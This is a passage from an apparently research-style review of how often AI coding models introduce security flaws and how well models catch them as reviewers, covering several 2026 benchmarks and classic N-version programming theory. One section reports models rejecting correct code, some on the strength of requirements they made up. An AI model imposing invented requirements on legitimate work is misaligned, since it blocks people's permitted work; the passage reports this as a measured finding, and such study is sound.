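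The choice of tasks has an enormous effect. Veracode uses 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with no security instructions in the prompt, as Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes. They cover only four kinds of flaw, and the failure rates for these could hardly be further apart:

| Kind of flaw | Failures, July 2026 | Failures, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 13% | 12.6% |
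| SQL injection | 17% | 16.3% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85% | 82% |
| Log injection | 88% | 87.4% |

With the same models, Veracode's October average would have been about 14% if it had tested only cryptography and SQL injection, and about 85% if it had tested only cross-site scripting and log injection.

The studies also tested different models. Veracode's averages cover 11 models in July and 18 in October, including some weak ones, while the 6% to 8% figure covers only two strong models. In Veracode (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the lowest failure rate, 27%, and the worst models failed at least half of the tasks.

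The studies also differ in how they identify vulnerabilities. Veracode uses its own product, Veracode Static Analysis, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), while de Moura and colleagues attack the running program. Both studies find that models almost always fail to prevent log injection, and this agreement across methods makes the finding one of the safest in the area.

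Veracode and the Bochum tests agree less about cross-site scripting. Veracode still finds an average failure rate of 82%, but OpenAI's newest flagship had no failures in the Bochum tests. This must be partly because Veracode averages over many models, and Qwen did as badly in the Bochum tests as anything in Veracode's data. A scanner may also flag safe code because it does not recognise a custom escaping function. The published figures are too coarse to separate these explanations.

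Finally, the studies use different denominators. Veracode counts failures among all tasks. Nearly all the code has correct syntax, but it may not do its job. De Moura and colleagues report 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol as a share of all programs. Its rate among working programs must be at least 13%, because they are a subset of all programs. The SPLASH figure for the same model, also among working programs, is about half that, so the difference must come from the tasks, the tests or the way the researchers ran the model. Counting broken programs makes little difference for single functions but matters much more for whole web applications, where *SoK* finds that many systems fail to produce a backend that runs.

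#### How much has Veracode's score improved?

The fall from 44% to 38% deserves some doubt. Vonk points out that the October pass rates for the four kinds of flaw average 50.4%, well below the headline pass rate of 62%. The July rates average about 49%, against a headline of 56%, so the headline rose by six points while the average rose by about one. Weighting the four kinds of flaw differently could explain the gap, but Veracode has not published its weights. It also tested a different set of models in October, so some of the gain may come from adding stronger models.

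Veracode describes the 73% as a record, up from a previous high of 68%. But in November 2025, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on what it called the same 80-task benchmark. By that comparison, the best score rose by one point in a year. The failure rate for log injection has also hardly changed since August 2025, when Security Today reported it as 88%.

Veracode also has a conflict of interest. Vonk notes that Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with the company's scanner beats a top model without one. This is a good reason to want the weights published, though the Bochum results suggest that Veracode is right about log injection.

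### Code that people committed

In all of these tests, researchers chose the tasks. Two other projects start from code that programmers actually committed.

Farhad and Dass (2026) built *LLMVul*, a dataset of C and C++ functions from public GitHub repositories. They searched about 321,000 commits in 1,200 repositories for signs of a coding assistant. For 89% of the functions they kept, the sign was a co-author tag that the tool had added to the commit. For the rest, it was a remark by the programmer, such as "generated with ChatGPT". The dataset contains 21,430 functions from 226 repositories, dated from November 2022 to September 2026. Two-thirds of the functions come from Claude Code. A tag proves that a tool took part in the commit, but not that a model wrote every line.

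Three tools then checked each function: Semgrep, Flawfinder (a scanner that looks up function calls in a list of risky ones), and a set of 54 text patterns. Farhad and Dass labelled a function vulnerable if at least two tools flagged it and safe if none did. By this rule, 1,540 functions (7.2%) are vulnerable, 17,211 are safe and 2,679 are uncertain.

Of the 1,540 vulnerable functions, 494 copy data into a buffer without checking its size (CWE-120), 478 write outside a buffer (CWE-787) and 411 have the vague label "dangerous function use". Another 75 have path traversal, 45 have integer overflow and 25 have operating-system command injection. The abstract gives the number of classes as 17, but the paper's table covers all the functions with eight. Counting the five extra classes grouped under "dangerous function use" brings the total to only 13.

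This ranking probably reflects the tools as much as the models. All three tools look largely for risky calls, so when two of them agree, they have often flagged the same call. They also analyze only the function, so they can flag a program that no attacker could exploit because the calling function has already checked the size of the data. None of them could detect a missing ownership check on an invoice page.

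Farhad and Dass inspected 100 of the flagged functions by hand and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.79), but kappa doesn't measure how often the tools were right. The sample also contained no functions from the "safe" group. That group may contain vulnerabilities the tools missed, since they cite a study in which six static analysers together found fewer than one in ten proven vulnerabilities.

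The share of vulnerable functions, 7.2% overall, also varies widely between projects. It is 20% in Nature, a programming language, and about 3% in Serial Studio, a data-visualisation program that supplies more than a quarter of all the functions. Another 77 vulnerable functions come from a repository where Google publishes security research, including demonstration attacks, so they are not typical of production code. The dataset has no functions written by human programmers, so it can't be used to compare assistants with the people they work with.

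#### Vulnerabilities traced to coding tools

Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab work backwards from published vulnerabilities. Many of these have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities in particular products. The lab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 CVEs that the researchers link to AI coding tools between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, out of 46,831 security advisories. They rate 43 of the 78 as critical or high severity.

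Vibe Security Radar explains how the researchers find them. They start with the commit that fixed a vulnerability and use `git blame`, which shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced it. They look for a coding tool's signature in that commit, and a language model then checks whether the commit really caused the vulnerability.

The count is a minimum. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and the search misses tools that leave no signature. Claude Code usually leaves one, which helps explain why it dominates the list. The researchers think the true number is five to ten times higher, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The simpler explanation for this rise is that models were writing more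 code, though it could also mean that they were writing worse code.

The individual cases include flaws that the benchmarks above hardly test. Of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's page, three let someone bypass authentication or authorization:

- A program called MyTube let visitors make themselves administrators without logging in.
- A plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, let everyone in when its list of permitted users was empty.
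- Another OpenClaw plugin compared that list with display names, which users can change, and not only with their fixed IDs.

Ten entries are far too few to rank weaknesses, and five of them concern OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 verified all ten, so the tracker may also omit weaknesses that the model tends to miss. Missing checks are hard to trace with `git blame`, because a fix that only adds an ownership check, for example, changes no existing line, and the search has to use a nearby line instead. If the tracker misses more of these cases as a result, it understates how common they are in generated code.

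## How well do language models find vulnerabilities, and which kinds do they miss?

In an October 2026 test of eight language models on real code changes, the best four each found about three in four known vulnerabilities, and the weakest found one in three. The models found memory errors more often than logic errors, and smaller studies suggest that missing access checks are even harder to find. Few studies count false alarms, so it is less clear how many the models raise.

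### Single functions

In early benchmarks, a model read a single function and labelled it vulnerable or safe. Researchers could collect thousands of examples from public fixes by treating the function before the fix as vulnerable and the function after it as safe.

A vulnerable function and its repaired version often differ by only a line or two, and a model can score well on a mixed collection without detecting that difference. It may have learned only that code handling memory or passwords is often labelled vulnerable. PrimeVul, a dataset by Ding and colleagues, therefore pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. Yang and colleagues note that detection dropped sharply under this more realistic evaluation.

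*Pair-correctness* is the share of pairs in which a model correctly calls the first version vulnerable and the second safe. A model that flags everything has perfect recall but a pair-correctness of zero.

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, used this measure on 100 pairs of Python functions from published vulnerabilities. Three models from late 2025, which saw only the function, gave these results:

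| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 21 | 54 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 | 28 | 31 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 20 | 49 | 12 |

The models could tell the two versions apart, but only slightly. Their pair-correctness is no better than chance, since guessing at random on each function would put about 25 pairs in each column. However, guessing would also get both versions wrong in about 25 pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so in only four. Subtracting the percentage of pairs where a model got both versions wrong from the percentage where it got both right gives its recall minus its false alarm rate. That difference is 17 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 11 for GLM-4.7 and 7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with zero for guessing.

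A low score on a benchmark of individual functions may be due to the benchmark rather than the model. Risse and colleagues argue that a function often cannot be labelled in isolation, because whether it is vulnerable usually depends on the code that calls it. For example, a function that reads `prices[i]` is safe if every caller checks that `i` is in bounds and vulnerable if one caller doesn't.

Models can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, as Ullah and colleagues found in 2024. Sun and Meng call such answers "Lucky Hits". They used GPT-4.1 to compare each explanation of a correctly flagged function with the published description of the vulnerability and its fix. Between 26% and 55% of the explanations were wrong, depending on the model and how much code it was given. Two security researchers checked 50 of these judgements, and one agreed with 96% of them and the other with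 94%. The standard is strict, since an explanation counts as wrong even if it describes a different but genuine flaw.

Letting the models see more code helped. In DREA, Sun and Meng's system, a planning model identifies a possible vulnerability in a function and has a smaller model search the repository for evidence. Pair-correctness rose to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 34% for GLM-4.7 and 30% for GPT-5.2. With DREA, DeepSeek flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions and GPT-5.2 flagged 53, but each gave the right reason for only 36.

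Repository access alone did not make DeepSeek accurate. When it searched without the smaller model, its pair-correctness was only 24%, and it flagged 64% of the repaired functions. It also didn't do better when it searched more. Within DREA, it used 37% more tokens on the vulnerable functions it missed than on those it caught. Sun and Meng conclude that the main obstacle is reasoning about security, not finding the relevant code.

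### SecPRBench: changes that introduced real vulnerabilities

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, SecPRBench, from 265 changes to nine widely used projects in C, C++ and Rust. They include the Firefox browser, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. Many earlier benchmarks of security review start from a fix and undo all or part of it, which centres the diff on the code that needs repair. SecPRBench instead uses the original change that introduced the flaw, along with whatever unrelated edits it contained. (Seven cases are exceptions, in which the change was a repair that failed to remove the flaw.)

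An agent traced each flaw back from its fix to the change that introduced it. Such tracing is unreliable, so the team checked the result, mostly by running the same attack on three versions of the program: before the change, after it, and after it with the fix added. The attack had to succeed on the second version and fail on the other two. Mechanical checks of this kind settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48.

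Reviewers get credit only for explaining the root cause of a flaw. In one case from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, a function had changed to expect one kind of table number, but an unchanged caller still passed another kind. A reviewer gets credit for explaining this mismatch, but not for a general warning about array bounds at the same call.

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the findings by first writing down three to six conditions that set the flaw apart from similar ones, then comparing the findings with them. Opus 5.5 was also one of the eight models under test, but this seems to have had little effect on the grades. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same reports, its grades matched Opus 5.5's on 96.9% of those that contained any findings. Opus 5.5's own results differed on only seven tasks, some in its favor and some against.

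The table shows recall in per cent, with the number of flaws in each group.

| Model | All (265) | Memory safety (125) | Logic errors (86) | Integer overflow (44) | Concurrency (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1 | 84.0 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2 | 82.4 | 67.4 | 79.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 70.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 61.6 | 68.2 | 60.0 |
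| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 69.6 | 43.0 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 18.6 | 45.5 | 0.0 |

The differences among the top four models are not statistically significant. These four did better than the rest mainly on the harder flaws. Of the flaws that only one to three other models found, each of the top four found about half, while each of the remaining models found at most one in five. Progress is also fast. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

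On average, the models found 73% of memory-safety flaws and 52% of logic errors. The four best models found 62% to 70% of logic errors, but each still did much better on memory-safety flaws. Part of the gap comes from V8, which supplies about a third of the logic errors and has the lowest recall of any project. With V8 excluded, every model still did worse on logic errors, by 4 to 22 percentage points, although several of these differences could be due to chance.

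These logic errors are a poor proxy for the shop's missing ownership check, because SecPRBench has no separate class for access control, and media decoders and database engines have few pages that could show one customer's invoice to another.

Recall also fell as flaws involved more files, from 70% for flaws that one file could explain to 39% for those that needed five or more.

Together, the eight models found 242 of the 265 flaws. Of the 23 that they all missed, 13 were logic errors. The models shared far more misses than they would have if their mistakes were independent, so a second model may not catch what the first one missed.

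#### The right file and the wrong flaw

In 68% of all misses, the model reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. In another 22% it reported nothing, and in 9% it reported problems only in other files. Naming the right file is fairly easy here, because the diff almost always includes it.

In one such miss, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request still pointing to memory after the program had freed it along with the connection. All eight models reported something in that file. Four reported that the program never freed the memory, which is nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT models labeled the line a logic bug.

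Some of these misses were close. GLM 5.3 identified that the request pointed into memory belonging to the connection, but classified this as a leak and a possible future hazard. Opus 5.5 gave no credit for that, though Sonnet 4.6 would have. A developer who read GLM's report carefully might well have found the real flaw. Other reports would have sent the developer to the wrong place. For one SQLite flaw, for example, Opus 5.5 described an error in a different loop.

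A more generous rule that gave credit for naming the right file would be useless. Under that rule, the models would be credited with finding the flaw in 75% of the repaired changes, where it no longer existed, compared with the 63% of flawed changes in which they explained it.

#### Two security tools

A model can behave quite differently depending on its *harness*, the program that gives it instructions and tools. Yang and colleagues compared two security harnesses with ordinary coding agents running the same models.

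| Harness | Model | Ordinary recall | Recall in security harness | Findings per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex Security | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 47.5% | 1.7 before, 1.2 after |
| Anthropic's Defending Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.8% | 81.5% | 2.5 before, 8.4 after |

(The second row covers the 260 changes that Anthropic's harness completed.)

Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it reported no problems at all for 21 of the 31 flaws that only the ordinary agent found. Defending Code raised recall by 7.7 points and found all ten concurrency flaws, but it reported more than three times as many problems and cost about ten times as much on a typical change. It also found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed, in reports that listed between 14 and 32 problems each.

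Developers have to read those reports, and one who looked only at the first finding might gain nothing from Defending Code, because the first finding was correct in at most 54.6% of changes with or without Defending Code. The comparison doesn't show that either tool is better overall. Codex Security may have saved developers from many false alarms, but SecPRBench cannot measure that.

### Missing checks

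Sun and Meng give results for individual weakness classes, including access control. The number of pairs in each class is very small.

| Class | Pairs | Pairs with both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 7 | 71.4% with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 13 | 69.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) | 7 | 42.9% to 57.1% across the three models |
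| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 7 | 14.3% to 28.6% across the three models |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 5 | 0% to 20% across the three models |

The percentages imply that there were only five pairs for access control, so the best result, 20%, is one correct pair, and one more would have doubled it to 40%. The 71.4% for code injection is likewise only five pairs out of seven. The table suggests that models handle data-flow flaws better than missing checks, but the samples are too small for a good estimate of how much better.

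One of the vulnerabilities in the dataset shows why these flaws are difficult. It comes from a Python package that manages drafts of records, and the repair changed the second half of one call:

```python
self.require_permission(identity, "publish")                 # vulnerable
self.require_permission(identity, "publish", record=draft)   # repaired
```

The vulnerable version checks whether the user may publish drafts in general, but not whether the user may publish this particular draft. Similarly, the shop's invoice page checked only that the visitor had logged in. A model that reads only this function could easily classify it as safe. DREA detected the vulnerability by comparing the function with similar ones elsewhere in the package, which all passed the draft to the check, and by finding that the general rule let anyone publish.

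#### Visible and invisible omissions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested missing checks more directly. They separated flaws that a reviewer can establish from the existing code from flaws that consist of protection that was never written. A change that deletes an ownership check is in the first group because the deletion appears in the diff, while a new page that never had the check is in the second.

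PRGuard's developers compared their system, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer. The table shows how many pull requests each reviewer blocked and in how many it named the actual flaw.

| | Visible flaws (17): blocked | Visible flaws: flaw named | Missing protection (14): blocked | Missing protection: flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 15 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
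| PRGuard | 13 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

CodeRabbit blocked nine pull requests with missing protection, but in at least six of them it objected to something else. Counting only the blocks would therefore make the two reviewers look equal on missing protection. In one example, a pull request let a visitor supply the number of a stored run without checking that the run belonged to the visitor's project. A reviewer blocked the change because of how it displayed secrets in the browser, and fixing that would have left other projects' data exposed.

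The comparison favours PRGuard, because Chen and colleagues had used it, running on GPT-5.5, to find 12 of the 31 flaws. Another part of their study avoids this problem. There, PRGuard identified the flaw in all 37 cases where a change visibly removed a protection, but in only three of the seven where a security fix left out one protective step. The second group is small, but the result was the same with both models they tried.

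#### Not every omission is hard to see

Results on memory and resource leaks make the overall pattern less clear. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, on entire projects with known flaws. Its collection of 265 flaws is different from the collection of the same size in SecPRBench.

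| Class | Flaws | Found by Codex | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource leak (CWE-772) | 50 | 78% | 90% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 49 | 76% | 90% |
| Memory leak (CWE-401) | 50 | 68% | 80% |
| Null pointer (CWE-476) | 35 | 63% | 46% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 28 | 50% | 64% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 17 | 41% | 88% |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 25 | 40% | 36% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 11 | 18% | 45% |

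Both agents found most of the leaks, even though a leak is also an omission, because the program opens a file or reserves memory and never releases it. Codex found only two of the 11 command injections, which are data-flow flaws. The distinction between data-flow flaws and omissions therefore does not fully explain which vulnerabilities models miss.

A likely explanation is that a leak leaves a clue in the code. A reader who sees a line that opens a file knows that another line should close it, but can't learn from the invoice page that invoices are private.

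An additional experiment on memory leaks fits this explanation. Large projects often have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, which the agents tended to overlook. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a list of these functions, Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. Knowing what the code should contain made the omissions much easier to find. None of these studies tried the equivalent for access control, a list of who may see what.

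#### Flaws from inside one company

Public vulnerabilities may not resemble those in a company's private code. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on confirmed flaws from their employer, Airbnb. Outside researchers, hired penetration testers and the company's own engineers had found the flaws. The models reviewed 40 pull requests that had each introduced a flaw and, in a separate test, searched 49 earlier versions of the code that each contained one.

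| Model | Found in pull requests (40) | Found in existing code (49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

These results come from single runs, and only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 also acted as the judge. Records of what each model did show that Opus 4.7 opened no files on 12 of the 40 pull requests, mostly small ones that changed a parameter or a setting. Such changes can easily open up access without looking dangerous.

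In another case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the same code, which let callers bypass an authorization check. Sonnet 4.6 described the code as an unconventional way to write the program. GPT-5.5 found that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri list four kinds of flaw that all three models consistently missed:

- flaws in business rules, and ways to exhaust a server's resources
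- libraries with known vulnerabilities, which the models had no database to look up
- responses containing fields meant only for internal use
- untrusted input that passed through several services before reaching a dangerous operation

The third kind resembles the invoice page, since the code does not show which fields are confidential. But the last is a data-flow flaw, which was hard to find because the data flow was long. Models can also miss short, familiar patterns. Three times, GPT-5.5 reported nothing after opening the file in which a program loaded YAML unsafely.

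The models' instructions were to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, which probably lowered recall on pull requests as well. Airbnb uses the same instructions in production, where false alarms might lead developers to stop reading the comments.

### False alarms

Recall means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer that flags everything would have perfect recall. The false alarm rate matters even more when flaws are rare.

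The reviewer in the opening hypothetical example found 15 of 20 flawed programs and raised false alarms on 10% of the safe ones, so about two-thirds of its reports were correct. Suppose it now reads 1,000 changes, of which only 20 have a flaw, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. It still finds 15 flaws, but it also raises 98 false alarms on the other 980 changes, so only 13% of its reports are correct.

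SecPRBench's repaired changes cannot be used to measure false alarms, because the judge gives credit only if the flaw is really in the code. On a repaired change it must therefore answer no, even if the reviewer wrongly reports the old flaw. Yang and colleagues say this and claim no false alarm rate. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also measure only recall.

Chen and colleagues do report both. PRGuard wrongly blocked five of 50 repaired pull requests (10%) with GPT-5.5 and four (8%) with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the arithmetic above, most alarms could still be false at those rates if few changes have flaws. But the repaired changes all touch security-sensitive code, so the rate on ordinary changes may be lower.

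#### Reports on live projects

Li and colleagues also ran their agents on 24 current projects and parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, and checked whether the reported flaws were real.

| Agent | Recall on the 265 known flaws | Reports on live projects | False | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 62% | 44 | 9 | 35 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 72% | 131 | 103 | 28 |

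Claude Code had the higher recall on known flaws, but on live projects it produced three times as many reports as the other tool and found fewer real flaws.

Codex was one of the tools being compared, but it also classified the reports as real or false, which could bias the comparison. Li and colleagues checked up to five real and five false reports by hand for each tool and repository, and agreed with Codex's classification on 94% of them. Codex produced so few reports per project that this sample should have included most of them. This makes the figures for Codex more trustworthy than they first appear, though an independent check of every report would be better.

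In 43 of its 103 false alarms, Claude Code mistook harmless code for a dangerous operation. In 20, it did not follow the program far enough. For example, it reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function could stop early without releasing some memory, but the calling function releases that memory whenever this happens. In another 19, it overlooked a safeguard or clean-up step. Codex made about 32 tool calls per reported flaw and Claude Code made 21, so Codex may have checked its suspicions more thoroughly.

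Conventional static analysers did no better. Li and colleagues sampled CodeQL's warnings and found that between 77% and 86% were false, depending on the programming language. CodeQL also produced more than 6,000 warnings on a single project. Claude Code's reports were about as unreliable, but there were only 131, few enough for a person to read. The best models in SecPRBench are newer than GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and their false alarm rates on live projects may be quite different.

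#### Rejecting correct code

Asking a model to explain its verdict can increase false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five older models whether solutions to short programming tasks met the stated requirements. Each task had a correct and a faulty solution. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, others also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected version if the model found a fault.

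The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct solutions from HumanEval, a common set of programming tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |

The longer prompts also made these models less likely to accept faulty code. GPT-4o had accepted only four faulty solutions (2.4%) with the shorter prompts, and it accepted none with the longer ones. But it also rejected 77 more correct solutions.

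Across all five models, nearly half of the mistaken rejections were for a supposed error in the program's logic, often with no example that would make the program fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the model had made up. A security reviewer could make a similar mistake by demanding an ownership check on a page of public products.

Applying these percentages to security review in 2026 would be wrong because the models are old, the functions are tiny, and the faults concern whether a program works rather than whether it is safe. The reviewers also could not run the code or look at other files. The study does show that changing the prompt can greatly reduce missed faults while greatly increasing false alarms, which would look like an improvement if only recall were reported.

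### Real discoveries, mostly in human code

In 2026, models also found many real flaws that had not been reported before. PRGuard found 12, each with a working demonstration, in five widely used projects, and the real flaws that Li and colleagues counted came from current versions of live software. But nearly all the evidence on recall and false alarms concerns human-written code. SecPRBench, for example, does not report separate results for model-written changes.

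## What would show that models write and miss the same flaws?

Some studies measure how often models introduce each class of flaw, and others measure how often reviewers miss each class. The two kinds of study usually use different code, and an overlap between their most frequent classes could matter a great deal or hardly at all. The escape rate is a better measure than this overlap because it counts the flawed programs that get past the reviewer.

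### The escape rate

Suppose a study covers *n* weakness classes. For each class, *p* is the introduction rate and *m* is the reviewer's miss rate. If no program has more than one flaw, then

```
escape rate = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + ... + pₙmₙ
            = n × (mean p × mean m + cov(p, m))
```

The first line adds up the programs that escape with a flaw of each class, counting none twice because no program has two flaws. The second line rearranges the definition of covariance, the mean of the products *pm* minus the product of the two means. The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss the classes that the generator introduces most often, and negative if it tends to miss the rare ones.

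Suppose a generator introduces three classes of flaw at rates of 6%, 3% and 1%, and two reviewers check its code. Reviewer A is worst at detecting the rarest class, and reviewer B is worst at detecting the most common one.

| Class | Introduced | Missed by A | Escape A | Missed by B | Escape B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 10% | 0.6% | 70% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 3% | 20% | 0.6% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 70% | 0.7% | 10% | 0.1% |
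| All | 10% | | 1.9% | | 4.9% |

Both reviewers have an average miss rate of 33.3% across the three classes, and the average introduction rate is 3.33%. A calculation that ignores the covariance multiplies the two averages together, then by the number of classes, and gets 3.3% for both reviewers. That is too high for A and too low for B, which lets through more than two and a half times as many flawed programs as A.

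On the flaws this generator writes, reviewer A's recall is 81% and reviewer B's is 51%. A benchmark with equal numbers of flaws in each class would not reveal this difference, because both reviewers would have a recall of 67%.

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) derived this sum for software faults in general. They average the miss rates, giving common faults more weight, and multiply the result by the expected number of faults. Because they count faults rather than programs, they don't need to assume that each program has at most one fault.

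The covariance depends on how researchers group flaws into classes. If they merged all three classes above into one, the covariance would be zero by definition, although the same programs would escape. Since the catalogue nests classes such as CWE-639 inside broader ones, studies should report the escape rate as well as the covariance.

### Why separate mistakes coincide

Flaws of the same class can also differ in how easy they are to write and to miss. Engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s while trying to make software more reliable for uses such as flight control. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. The method works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't help predict whether another will fail on it.

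Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate teams are not enough to achieve this. For each input, they considered all the programs that people might write for the task, and the share of these that would fail. Call this share the input's difficulty, *d*. Two separately written programs both fail on the input with probability *d*², so over all inputs the chance of a double failure is

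```
mean of d² = (mean d)² + variance of d
```

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin gives tails half the time, but both give tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but if the first gives tails, the 60% condition becomes more likely, so the chance that the second gives tails rises to 52%. In the same way, a program's failure suggests that the input was hard.

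The effect is much larger when a few inputs cause all the failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of uses never cause a failure. A program fails 0.58% of the time on average, and two separately written programs fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only 0.0034% of the time, about a hundred times less often.

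Two reviewers can also miss the same flaws because those flaws are hard to find. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of 50 easy flaws and 50% of 50 hard ones, so each misses 30 flaws out of 100. If their misses are independent within each group, about 13 flaws would get past both, compared with 9 if all the flaws were equally hard. This could happen even if the reviewers had no training data in common. Some overlap between two models is therefore weak evidence of a shared blind spot, unless the researchers have accounted for difficulty.

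#### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

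Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. The programs came from two universities, but in a preliminary analysis all the common faults involved programs from both.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four of the students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree in borderline cases.

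Knight and Leveson offer two explanations that are also relevant to generated code. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes, leaving the common ones. Coding agents usually run functional tests before a review, and a missing ownership check is the kind of mistake those tests miss.

The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to others. Writing several versions can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that taking a vote among three of the programs was on average about ten times as reliable as using a single program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents forty years after the original. It found 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently,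 and most involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found that programs from different models failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Both studies tested models on writing code, not on reviewing it.

#### When the two sides find different things hard

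Reviewing code is a different job from generating it, so different tasks may be difficult for each. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs written by different methods, where the difficulty of each input depends on the method. The variance in difficulty is then replaced by the covariance between the two methods' difficulties. This covariance can be negative if one method tends to do well where the other does badly, in which case the two fail together less often than independence would predict.

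Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this mathematics to a generator and a reviewer. For one class of flaw, let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the generator writes the flaw on task *x*, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer then misses it. The escape rate for that class is

```
mean of p(x)m(x) = mean p × mean m + cov(p, m)
```

The covariance here is across tasks within a class, whereas the earlier formula has the covariance across classes. (The factor *n* is gone because this formula averages over tasks instead of adding up classes.)

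Missing ownership checks are one example. Half the tasks are pages like the invoice page, in a project where every similar page already has the check. The generator omits it 2% of the time, and the reviewer misses 10% of those omissions. The other half are background exports with nothing similar to copy. There the generator omits the check 18% of the time, and the reviewer misses 50% of the omissions. Multiplying the average omission rate (10%) by the average miss rate (30%) predicts an escape rate of 3%, but the true rate is 4.6%. A study that looked only at the class as a whole would not show that the gap comes from combining two kinds of task.

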